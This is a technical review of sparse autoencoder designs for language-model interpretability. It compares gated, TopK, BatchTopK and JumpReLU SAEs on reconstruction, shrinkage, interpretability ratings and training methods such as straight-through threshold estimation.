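Another explanation is that a strong L1 penalty damages the dictionary. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then discarding its weaker activations is sometimes better than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty. Their result also suggests that this kind of pruning would close some of the gap between baseline and gated SAEs.

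The best gated and baseline dictionaries are nearly equal in quality, but if the penalty does damage the dictionary, this comparison understates the benefit of gating. Baseline training could match that quality only in an SAE with three to five times as many active latents.

The encoders differed more clearly than the dictionaries. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit helped the gated SAE much less than the baseline, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the baseline's shrinkage does not fully explain the difference. Much of the gated SAE's advantage therefore seems to come from an encoder that makes better use of a similar dictionary.

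### Shrinkage and gains on larger models

The ablations and the correction test used one kind of activation in GELU-1L, a single-layer model. The researchers plotted the results without tabulating them, so readers have to estimate the size of each effect from curves. Shrinkage varied widely between sites in the larger models, and correcting it could help more at some of them than it did in GELU-1L.

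The tables for Pythia and Gemma allow a rough check. If removing shrinkage were the whole gain, gating would help little where the baseline hardly shrinks its outputs. These are the seven matched pairs from the benchmark, ordered by the baseline's relative reconstruction bias γ:

| Site | Baseline γ | Gated L0 as share of baseline L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream, layer 4 | 0.974 | 58% |
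| Pythia-2.8B, attention, layer 4 | 0.930 | 40% |
| Pythia-2.8B, MLP, layer 16 | 0.919 | 48% |
| Gemma-7B, MLP, layer 20 | 0.894 | 43% |
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 0.879 | 44% |
| Gemma-7B, attention, layer 6 | 0.846 | 30% |
| Gemma-7B, attention, layer 20 | 0.802 | 45% |

The baseline in the first row shrinks its outputs so little that the best correction would multiply them by only 1.03. The gated SAE still used 42% fewer active latents while recovering slightly more of the loss. This reduction is the smallest of the seven, so shrinkage may account for some of the gain, but the other six rows show no clear trend.

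This is only indirect evidence that the GELU-1L result holds on larger models. Strong activations dominate γ, so the weak activations in the first row could still be much too small. The comparison also can't show whether the rest of the gain comes from the encoder or the dictionary.

### Encoder and dictionary quality in later work

With synthetic data, researchers know the true features, so they can score an SAE's encoder and dictionary separately. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measures encoder quality by how well the learned feature strengths correlate with the true ones, and dictionary quality by how well the learned directions match the true ones.

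In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to test what limits SAEs when familiar features occur in new combinations. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the L1-penalised problem separately for each input. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it still fell short, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. If that also holds for language models, the near-tie between the best gated and baseline dictionaries suggests that gating did little to fix the larger problem of wrong dictionary directions.

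The gradient-pursuit test is limited because a dictionary can also reconstruct well with the wrong directions. In Bal's toy network, 22 features are well represented, and a feature counts as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. L1 SAEs with an L0 of 4.4 recovered 77% of these features, while those with an L0 of 14.7 recovered only 15%, despite a much lower reconstruction error. TopK SAEs with four active latents recovered all the features. The L1 penalty may therefore have harmed the directions as well as the magnitudes, although this network has only eight dimensions.

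Results on real language models are mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues on Pythia-160M, where finding the strengths separately for each input, fully or in part, generally improved scores for probing and model interventions. It also describes SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, these reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but did worse on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a property of the text.

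Trained SAEs do not always clearly outperform SAEs with random directions on such tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder directions were fixed at random values, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more of the variance in the activations in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at sparse probing in only 21 and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20. Each setting had only three training runs, so some real differences may have been too small to detect.

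## Are gated latents as easy to interpret?

Raters found gated latents about as easy to interpret as baseline latents in an April 2024 study, and about as easy as TopK and JumpReLU latents in a July 2024 study. An SAE could in principle lower its L0, the number of active latents, by using one latent for a mixture of features that often occur together, which would be harder to describe. Halving the number of active latents therefore saves a researcher work only if each latent stays about as easy to understand.

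### The blinded study of April 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked expert raters to judge randomly chosen latents from gated and baseline SAEs. Five raters judged 150 latents for Pythia-2.8B, each taking one gated and one baseline latent for every combination of site and layer in the benchmark. Seven raters judged 192 latents for Gemma-7B in the same way, except that one rater judged two latents per SAE instead of one.

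The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which SAE, site or layer each one came from. For each latent, they looked for an explanation of its behavior, especially on the inputs that activated it most strongly, and wrote the explanation down if they found one. They then judged whether the latent was interpretable, answering Yes, Maybe or No.

The raters were blinded, except that they knew which site the 64 Gemma attention latents came from. A debugging issue had led them to judge these separately. They still did not know which latents were gated, so this cannot have directly favored either design.

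The researchers scored No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. They paired each gated latent with a baseline latent that the same rater had judged at the same site and layer of the same model. A strict rater or a difficult layer lowers both scores in a pair, so it has little effect on the difference between them. The researchers did not match pairs on L0, which could also affect how clear a latent looks.

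| Latents | Pairs | Mean difference (gated minus baseline) | 90% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

A mean difference of 0.13 is small. The study would have found the same difference if raters had scored 22 of the 171 gated latents one step higher than their baseline partners, for example Maybe instead of No, and had given both latents in every other pair the same score.

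### Why "comparable" and not "better"

If gated latents were no more interpretable than baseline ones, chance would still produce a result at least this favorable to them about 6% of the time. This p-value is just above the usual 5% cut-off. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for gated latents being worse, would give a p-value of roughly .12.

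The confidence interval is more informative than the missed cut-off, since a very small study could miss the cut-off even if the two kinds of latent differed. The interval starts at 0, so gated latents are unlikely to be noticeably harder to interpret, which was the main worry. It ends at 0.26, about an eighth of the scale, so they are also unlikely to be much easier. The results were similar for each model separately, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma.

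Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, where they called gated SAEs "either comparably or more interpretable" and gave a confidence interval of 0%–13% for the increase. These figures match the paper's interval divided by 2, the length of the scale. The 13% is therefore the top of the interval, and it resembles the mean difference of 0.13 only by coincidence, since that difference is 6.5% of the scale. The 13% also doesn't mean that 13% more latents were interpretable, because a move from No to Maybe counts as half the scale.

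### Differences between sites and raters

Each site has the same number of pairs, so the overall difference is the average of the three site differences. Almost all of it comes from the MLP outputs. Gated and baseline latents scored nearly the same at the attention outputs, and the baseline latents scored slightly higher on the residual stream.

Correcting for testing three sites would raise the MLP result's p-value from .003 to about .009, which is still significant. The result is best treated as tentative, though, because the researchers found it in a follow-up analysis that also broke the data down by layer and by rater, and the evidence that the gated advantage varies between sites is borderline (p = .047). They don't explain why MLP outputs should benefit more.

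On Gemma, some raters also seem to have been more generous than others (p = .03), but there was no sign that they differed in how much they preferred gated latents (p = .76). On Pythia, there was weaker evidence that their generosity differed (p = .13), but their preference for gated latents may have varied (p = .05). The researchers conclude that a significant part of this kind of labeling is subjective. Each latent had only one rater, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would agree about the same latent.

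### The July 2024 study on Gemma 2 9B

*Jumping Ahead* compared 81 gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. For each of three sites at layers 9, 20 and 31, it used three SAEs of each type, with L0s as close as possible to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each rated one latent from every SAE, for a total of 405 ratings. This time they judged whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing, and they saw examples from its whole range of activation strengths.

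The three designs got similar shares of Yes, Maybe and No. With 135 ratings per design, the study could have missed modest differences. If half of a design's latents got a Yes, the 95% interval for that share would be about ±8 percentage points. A random sample this small would also rarely include any of the few latents that fire very often, which tend to be less interpretable.

The study had no baseline SAEs, so it can't confirm or overturn the April result. It found that newer designs had better reconstructions than gated SAEs, but that their latents were not obviously easier or harder to interpret.

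### Scoring latents with a language model

Human ratings are slow, and an SAE can have over a hundred thousand latents. The researchers therefore also used Gemini Flash, a Google language model, to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs:

1. Gemini Flash received text passages that activated the latent to different degrees, with each activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. It wrote a short explanation of what the latent responds to.
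3. Using only this explanation, it predicted the latent's activation on every token of the same passages.
4. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the explanation was of no use.

JumpReLU latents had a slightly higher average correlation than gated ones. The researchers call the improvement "small but notable" and warn that the averages hide a lot of variation within each design. They also pooled SAEs with very different L0 values, so the comparison isn't at equal sparsity.

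The control was a JumpReLU SAE with random weights on the residual stream of layer 20. Its latents had much lower correlations, which shows that the method distinguishes trained latents from random ones. But their average correlation was still clearly above zero, so a language model can partly predict the activations of even a random direction from a description in words. Trained SAEs also got some of their lowest scores at layer 20, so part of the gap between the control and the trained SAEs' overall averages may come from the choice of layer.

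*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied a harder version of this control to several newer designs, though not to gated SAEs. A language model described each latent and then guessed which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.50. A fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average. An SAE of the same design scored 0.88 even though its dictionary directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

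This near-tie is less damaging than it seems, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. A unit vector can meet that limit and still have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder rows at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Even so, a gap of 0.02 between a normal SAE and a heavily restricted one suggests that small differences in these scores are weak evidence of which design found better features.

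The scale also depends on how many of the test passages activate the latent. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, has a similar score based on 14 passages: two with the strongest activations, two sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten chosen at random. A typical latent is off in nearly all random passages, so a judge that always answered "none of them" would be right about ten times out of 14, or 71%. Most of the useful range therefore lies between 71% and 100%.

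### Weak activations

The researchers hoped that gated latents would be less noisy than baseline ones at *low* activations, which is the advantage the gated design gave most reason to expect. The April study was poorly suited to test this because its raters concentrated on each latent's strongest activations. The July raters did see weak activations, but they had no baseline latents to compare them with.

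Automated scores can also underrepresent weak activations. When a test samples passages in proportion to activation, a passage with an activation of 10 is 20 times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 0.5.

Another weakness of the Gemini Flash scores is that the model made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation. Suppose a latent fires on commas, but only in French text. All the passages that activate it are in French, so the explanation "fires on commas" would predict its activations well there but fail on English text. *SAEBench* avoids this by testing the explanation on other passages, most of them random. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, proposes guidelines for writing explanations that hold across a broader set of contexts.

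### Effects on the model's output

All these ratings describe the inputs that activate a latent, not how the language model uses that information. Raters would say Yes to a latent that fires on every mention of a city, even if it had no influence on the next word, and No to one that fires in apparently unrelated places, even if it always made the same kind of word more likely.

Paulo and colleagues used intervention scoring, which rates how well a person or model can explain the effects of changing a latent. They found that it accounts for latents that existing scores don't capture. Some latents that raters called uninterpretable may therefore have a clear role in the model, but nobody has reported how the share of such latents differs between gated and baseline SAEs.

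### Do the ratings predict usefulness?

*Jumping Ahead* acknowledges that it is unclear how well human or automated ratings reflect an SAE's usefulness for later work, such as analyzing a model's computation or controlling its behavior. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's dictionary direction to the residual stream to push the model's text towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs, 18 of them gated, on three language models. They scored each SAE on interpretability, with a method like *SAEBench*'s, and on steering, by how well the steered text included the concept, stayed relevant to the instruction and was fluent.

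To compare the two scores, they checked in every pair of SAEs whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's τ, their measure of agreement, is 1 if the scores agree in every pair, 0 if they agree in half, and −1 if they agree in none. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

For the other four designs, τ was between 0.32 and 0.42. For gated SAEs it was −0.20, since the two scores ranked only 61 of 153 pairs in the same order. With 18 SAEs, a value this far from zero could easily arise by chance (p = .26), so it doesn't show that more interpretable gated SAEs steer worse. There is also no evidence that a gated SAE's interpretability score predicts how well it steers.

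τ also varied with sparsity. Among SAEs of all designs, it was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, which is within the range of the July study, and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520. Ratings may therefore be a better guide for sparse SAEs than the overall figure suggests.

Wang and colleagues then steered only with the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores at least doubled on all three models, but an SAE's interpretability score did not predict how much its steering score improved (τ = −0.07 overall and 0.03 for gated SAEs).

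## How do TopK and JumpReLU get the same separation without an auxiliary loss?

A gated SAE with shared encoder rows computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE. Each latent outputs zero up to a threshold and its unchanged pre-activation above it. They differ in how they are trained. A gated SAE learns its thresholds indirectly, through an L1 penalty and an auxiliary reconstruction, because a step function has no usable gradient. A JumpReLU SAE trains its thresholds directly to limit L0, using an estimated gradient. A TopK SAE has no thresholds to train, since it keeps the K largest pre-activations on each input.

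Like the baseline encoder, TopK and JumpReLU use a single number per latent, but nothing in their training subtracts the cut-off from the values above it.

### Charging for the count instead of the size

*Jumping Ahead*, which introduced JumpReLU SAEs in July 2024, uses a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents on the input x.

If the dictionary directions are orthogonal and have length one, the L0 penalty keeps a latent with true value a when a² exceeds λ, and it leaves that value unchanged. The L1 penalty instead subtracts λ/2 from every latent that stays on.

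The table compares the two penalties when both set everything below 1 to zero, which takes λ = 2 for L1 and λ = 1 for L0.

| True value a | Output under L1 | Squared error | Output under L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Both penalties leave the same latents active, but L1 adds an error of 1 for each of them. Statisticians call the L1 rule soft thresholding and the L0 rule hard thresholding. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the common SAE activation functions from this kind of calculation: an L1 penalty leads to a shifted ReLU, an L0 penalty to JumpReLU, and a fixed limit on the number of active latents to TopK. (It halves the squared error in its loss, so its L0 cut-off is √(2λ) instead of √λ.)

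### Why the average loss has a slope

Like the obvious loss for the gated SAE, the L0 loss has zero gradient with respect to a latent's threshold θ on any single input, unless the pre-activation equals θ.

Training aims to lower the average loss over inputs, which changes smoothly with θ even though the loss on a single input jumps. Suppose a latent's pre-activation always equals its feature's true strength, and the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Moving θ from 2 to 2.01 switches the latent off on the 0.25% of inputs with strengths in that gap. With λ = 1, the penalty on each of those inputs falls by 1 and the squared error rises by about 4, so the loss rises by about 3. The average loss therefore rises by about 0.0075, a slope of 0.75.

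| Threshold θ | Average squared error | Average penalty | Average loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.875 | 0.885 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.167 | 0.75 |

The minimum is at θ = 1, which is √λ, as in the calculation for a single latent.

*Jumping Ahead* derives the slope for any dictionary:

slope for latent i = (average of Iᵢ over inputs exactly at the threshold − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

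In this formula, Iᵢ is the rate at which the squared error grows when inputs at the threshold lose latent i, λ is the penalty each of those inputs then avoids, and the density pᵢ(θᵢ) is how common such inputs are. If Iᵢ averages more than λ, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold; otherwise, if the average is less than λ, training raises it. In the example, Iᵢ averages θ² and the density is 0.25, so at θ = 2 the slope is (4 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.75.

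The density scales the slope without changing its sign, so with an orthogonal dictionary every latent should end up with the same threshold, √λ, however rare its feature is. When directions overlap, switching a latent on at strength θ reduces the error by 2mθ − θ², where m is the average amount of the input along the latent's direction that the other latents leave unexplained, taken over inputs at the threshold. This equals θ² when m = θ, as in the orthogonal case. When m is only half of θ, perhaps because many of those inputs contain interference and not the feature, switching the latent on doesn't reduce the error, and training pushes the threshold up. This is why each latent needs its own threshold, and it also gives a loss-based reason for the high thresholds in Nanda's toy example.

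### Estimating the slope from a batch

A batch of 4,096 activation vectors will almost never contain one whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, so the slope has to be estimated from nearby inputs. A standard method is kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely values fall around a point by counting the values in a narrow window and dividing by the window's width and the total number of values. In the example, a window of width 0.1 around θ = 2 would hold about 102 of the 4,096 inputs, and 102 / (4,096 × 0.1) is about 0.25, the correct density.

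*Jumping Ahead* gets this estimate out of ordinary training code with a straight-through estimator. The SAE runs normally, step function included. When the software works backwards to compute gradients, it replaces the true slope of the step, which is zero, with a made-up one. For a pre-activation z and a window of width ε centred on θ, the made-up slopes with respect to θ are:

- −1/ε for the step function that counts the latent in L0, if z is inside the window, and 0 otherwise
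- −θ/ε for the JumpReLU output, if z is inside the window, and 0 otherwise

With ε = 0.001, the first of these is −1,000, a steep slope that applies to very few inputs. Averaged over a batch, the made-up gradient is a kernel density estimate of the true slope of the expected loss.

In the example with θ = 2 and λ = 1, an input just above the threshold turns the latent on and leaves almost no error, so Iᵢ is 0 and the input contributes 0 − 1 = −1. An input just below the threshold leaves the latent off and a strength of about 2 unexplained, so Iᵢ is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the input contributes 8 − 1 = 7. The average of the two contributions is 3, and multiplying it by the density of 0.25 gives the true slope of 0.75.

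The term "straight-through estimator" dates from 2013, but *Jumping Ahead* points out that even the learning rule of the perceptron, a neural network from 1958, can count as one. The usual justification for these estimators is a loose argument that the fake slope points in roughly the right direction. The connection to density estimation gives a more precise justification and explains the effect of the window's width, ε. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy because it depends on only a handful of inputs, while one that is too wide biases the estimate by including inputs for which the threshold doesn't matter.

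The researchers rescaled the language model's activations so that their squared length averaged one, then tried different window widths ε and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites. If a latent's pre-activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about four inputs in a batch of 4,096 would fall inside a window this narrow. The researchers suspect there are more principled ways to choose ε. The window's shape mattered little, as smooth kernels such as the Gaussian gave similar results to a rectangle.

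The JumpReLU code trains the logarithm of each threshold θ, so θ can't become negative. It also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations before comparing them with θ. When θ is below ε/2, its window extends below zero, and negative pre-activations that fell inside it would distort the gradient estimate. This matters early in training because every θ starts at 0.001.

### What the L0 penalty does not touch

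The estimator supplies a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder rows, biases and dictionary learn from the reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU training achieves the gated SAE's aim more fully than the gated loss does, because the L1 penalty in the gated loss also trains the encoder rows shared with the magnitude path. The L0 penalty still affects JumpReLU's other parameters indirectly, since the thresholds determine which inputs each latent learns from.

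Rescaling a latent can lower an L1 penalty but not an L0 penalty, because it also leaves the number of active latents unchanged. The researchers kept decoder directions at length one in their experiments but later found that dropping this constraint didn't affect the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

The JumpReLU loss has no auxiliary term, so each training step encodes and decodes once, as in a baseline SAE. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents without resampling. The L0 loss may not be the only reason, because the same recipe initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised λ gradually.

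λ remains awkward to choose because the L0 it produces is only known after training. *Jumping Ahead* offers a variant that aims for a chosen number of active latents, T:

penalty = λ(‖f‖₀ / T − 1)²

On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way with λ = 1 ended close to their targets and had a similar trade-off. As written, the penalty applies to each input separately. If T is 50 and half the inputs use 25 latents while the other half use 75, the average is on target but every input has a penalty of 0.25λ. Unlike the ordinary L0 penalty, this variant therefore discourages inputs from using different numbers of latents.

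### ProLU, a parallel attempt

Glen Taggart had tried to train a threshold three months earlier in his post *ProLU* (2024), which appeared in April, the same month as the gated SAE. He was addressing a different problem with the baseline, which is that a ReLU latent with a nonzero bias can give the correct value at only one strength. ProLU outputs the projection m when both m and m + b are positive, and zero otherwise. With b = −1, it is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.

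The bias b has no gradient, so Taggart invented two substitute gradients. The first gives b the slope it would have in an ordinary ReLU, which is 1 whenever the latent is active. The second is a straight-through estimator that replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a ReLU. On an active latent, it gives b a slope of m and changes the slope for m from 1 to 1 + m.

If b is −1 and m is 5, the straight-through version of ProLU gives b a slope of 5. The JumpReLU estimator would give the threshold a slope of zero, because 5 is far outside the window around 1. The true slope of the average loss depends only on inputs at the threshold, so ProLU's gradient isn't an estimate of it. Taggart knew that his gradients didn't follow the loss, and suggested that the gains might come less from correct scaling than from invented gradients that "happened to point more in the direction of what we actually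 want".

Taggart recalled that using the invented gradient for the bias alone, with the true slope for m, had worked significantly worse, and he had no explanation for this. *Jumping Ahead* succeeds in using its estimator only for the threshold, but it has a narrow window and a different penalty. ProLU still trains with an L1 penalty that pulls activations down, although Taggart's plots suggested less shrinkage than in a ReLU SAE.

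Gao and colleagues also confirmed that SAEs trained with the straight-through version never had an L0 above 25, however small the L1 coefficient, so the coefficient did not give normal control over sparsity. ProLU also reconstructed less well than gated and TopK SAEs, so *Jumping Ahead* left it out of its comparisons.

### TopK: fixing the number of latents

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of training a threshold altogether. Their June 2024 paper revived the k-sparse autoencoder of 2013:

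f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

If the pre-activations are 3.0, 0.4, 2.1, 1.9 and −0.5 and K is 2, TopK outputs activations of 3.0, 0, 2.1, 0 and 0. The main loss is only the squared error, and the latents it keeps receive ordinary gradients.

The encoder has no bias b_enc. Gao and colleagues found that adding one didn't affect the final error, though training without it took slightly longer. They note that without the bias, TopK is a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly K latents pass. In the example, any threshold from 1.9 up to just below 2.1 would work.

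With an orthogonal dictionary, keeping the K largest values is the best choice of K latents, because each latent kept reduces the squared error by the square of its value. It also gives the same result as an L0 penalty whose λ varies by input. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes a similar point in its analysis of SAE designs, where TopK corresponds to a separate sparsity multiplier for every input.

TopK creates its own problem with dead latents. A latent that never reaches the top K receives no gradient, and in one set of runs without countermeasures up to 90% of latents died. Gao and colleagues use two remedies. They start each encoder row parallel to its dictionary direction, and they add a loss term called AuxK:

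1. Mark as dead every latent that has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million.
2. Compute what the SAE failed to reconstruct, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct e.
4. Add the squared error of that reconstruction to the loss, multiplied by a small number, typically 1/32.

With these measures, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation because it can reuse the encoder's output.

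A TopK SAE still trains without AuxK, whereas a gated SAE needs its auxiliary loss. *Jumping Ahead* found that AuxK improved reconstruction only slightly.

Finding the K largest values takes a partial sort of all the pre-activations. *Jumping Ahead* replaced this sort with a much faster approximate algorithm that gave similar results. Gao and colleagues also used TopK's sparsity to skip multiplications by zero, which leaves the encoder's forward pass as the only full matrix multiplication. In theory, this cuts the compute for a training step by up to a factor of six when very few latents are active.

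A fixed K lets a researcher set L0 directly, but Gao and colleagues thought that using exactly K latents for every token was probably suboptimal, and that limiting the average number would be better. Their SAEs also overfitted to the K used in training. Reconstructions improved when a trained SAE used slightly more latents, but became substantially worse when it used many more. Training on a weighted sum of two losses, one at K and one at 4K, fixed this but slightly reduced quality at K.

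Some later TopK designs use penalties again. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains SAEs on image models, adds two sparsity penalties that act on the activations before TopK selects among them.

### BatchTopK: sharing the limit across a batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaces the limit on each input's active features with a limit on the average per input. For a batch of n inputs, the SAE keeps the n × K largest activations in the whole batch.

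Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two inputs. The first has pre-activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and the second has 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the directions are orthogonal and the pre-activations are correct, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the values the SAE drops.

| Design | Kept on first input | Kept on second input | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 0.3 | 9.30 |
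| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.39 |

TopK drops a strong activation of 3 from the first input and keeps a nearly useless one of 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK also keeps four activations in total, but chooses the four that reduce the error most. In terms of an L0 penalty, BatchTopK sets one λ for the whole batch.

Selecting across a batch makes an input's activations depend on the other inputs in the batch. This is acceptable in training, but a trained SAE should encode the same activation vector the same way every time. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a single JumpReLU threshold for all latents. In the example batch, the smallest activation kept is 2. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also train with BatchTopK and then use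 a fixed threshold.

A BatchTopK SAE therefore also becomes a JumpReLU SAE, but all its latents share one threshold, while *Jumping Ahead* trains a separate threshold for each latent. Gao and colleagues had tried the same switch to a threshold on ordinary TopK SAEs. The threshold matched TopK when it left fewer latents active than in training, and did worse otherwise.

In the trained SAEs, only one latent fired on some inputs and more than 80 fired on others. Many of the inputs with the fewest active latents were the special token that marks the start of a text, whose activation vector carries little information. TopK would still have used K latents on that token.

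BatchTopK still uses the AuxK loss, and it sorts more values at once than TopK does. With 16,384 latents and a batch of 4,096, the size Bussmann and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, the SAE keeps the largest 131,072 of about 67 million pre-activations at K = 32.

Bussmann and colleagues present direct control over sparsity as their method's main advantage over JumpReLU. To get about 16 active latents, their JumpReLU SAEs needed λ = 0.004 on GPT-2 Small but λ = 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B, and they had to find these values by trial. Their claim that JumpReLU cannot target an explicit sparsity level is too strong, because *Jumping Ahead* had already described a variant that does. That variant still has a λ, though, and only approaches its target.

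### The designs side by side

The compute requirements below are relative to a baseline training step with the same number of latents, and exclude running the language model. Every design also requires choosing a learning rate and a number of latents.

| Design | What decides whether a latent fires | What enforces sparsity | Extra loss terms | Cost per step | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
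| Baseline | Pre-activation above zero | L1 penalty on activations | None, but needs resampling | One encode, one decode | λ, resampling schedule |
| Gated | Gate pre-activation above zero | L1 penalty on positive gate pre-activations | Auxiliary reconstruction that trains the gate | About 50% more, for a second decode | λ, and a resampling schedule with the original loss |
| TopK | Among the K largest on that input | K | AuxK, to revive dead latents | A partial sort, plus about 10% for AuxK | K, number of dead latents in AuxK, AuxK weight |
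| BatchTopK | In training, among the n × K largest in the batch; afterwards, above one shared threshold | K, as an average | AuxK | A partial sort over the whole batch, plus AuxK | Same as TopK |
| JumpReLU | Pre-activation above the latent's own learned threshold | L0 penalty, which trains only the thresholds | None | About the same as baseline | λ, window width ε, starting threshold |

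## How did gated SAEs compare with their successors, and where are they used now?

Within three months of the gated SAE's publication, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had matched or beaten it on reconstruction. Gated SAEs kept one advantage, in that fewer of their latents fire on a large share of tokens. Google DeepMind, which developed gated SAEs, chose JumpReLU for the SAEs it released publicly. Researchers now use gated SAEs mostly as a baseline for newer designs, though a few have adapted them for special purposes.

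### Comparisons in June and July 2024

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the first comparison, which covered ReLU, ProLU, gated and TopK SAEs. With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a clearly better tradeoff between L0 and squared error than ReLU and ProLU SAEs, but were only comparable to gated SAEs. The researchers also put reconstructions from SAEs with 131,072 latents back into GPT-2 Small and measured the language model's loss. TopK beat every other design on this test, including the gated one. They concluded that TopK performed best overall.

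The two tests differ in both the number of latents and the measure, so we can't tell from them whether TopK's lead grows with SAE size. The measure probably explains at least part of the difference in its lead, because TopK's advantage over earlier designs was generally larger on the language model's loss than on squared error. When the researchers compared SAEs with an L0 of 128 and the same squared error, the TopK ones worsened the model's predictions less.

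Even the largest TopK SAE, with 16 million latents, was far from a perfect replacement for GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%. But GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Anthropic's interpretability team published its own comparison the same month in *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024), on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Gated and TopK SAEs were both significantly better than standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the two performed about equally well. In both designs, the team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but it let the lengths of the dictionary directions vary only in the gated SAEs. The team asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

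In July, *Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. The researchers measured how much each one added to the language model's loss on about two million tokens.

At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently increased the language model's loss less than gated SAEs did. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. The researchers called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods. They published plots without tables, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine. All these SAEs were trained on activations from one language model, but the researchers mention very similar results from unpublished early experiments on Pythia models.

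The July test favored gated SAEs in one respect, because every design had the same number of latents even though gated SAEs take more computation to train. JumpReLU won without the extra latents that the April benchmark had given to the design that took less computation to train.

Another choice may have slightly favoured JumpReLU. The researchers trained all three designs with the same learning rate and without momentum, which carries over part of an optimiser's previous steps. They had found that low momentum gave JumpReLU SAEs a slightly better trade-off, but they report testing this only for JumpReLU.

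OpenAI and DeepMind each ranked its own new design first. Anthropic tested two designs, neither of which it had invented, and found that they tied. In all three comparisons, gated SAEs performed much closer to their successors than to the baseline.

### How many of the active latents matter?

The July researchers also checked whether an SAE's active latents contribute equally to the language model's next prediction. For each token, they estimated each latent's effect on the model's score for the correct next token by multiplying the latent's activation by a gradient. They converted the sizes of these effects into shares that add up to one. They then raised e to the power of the shares' entropy to get an effective number of latents, and divided that by the number of active latents.

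Suppose four latents are active. If each has a quarter of the total effect, the effective number is 4 and the ratio is 1. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6 and the ratio is 0.64.

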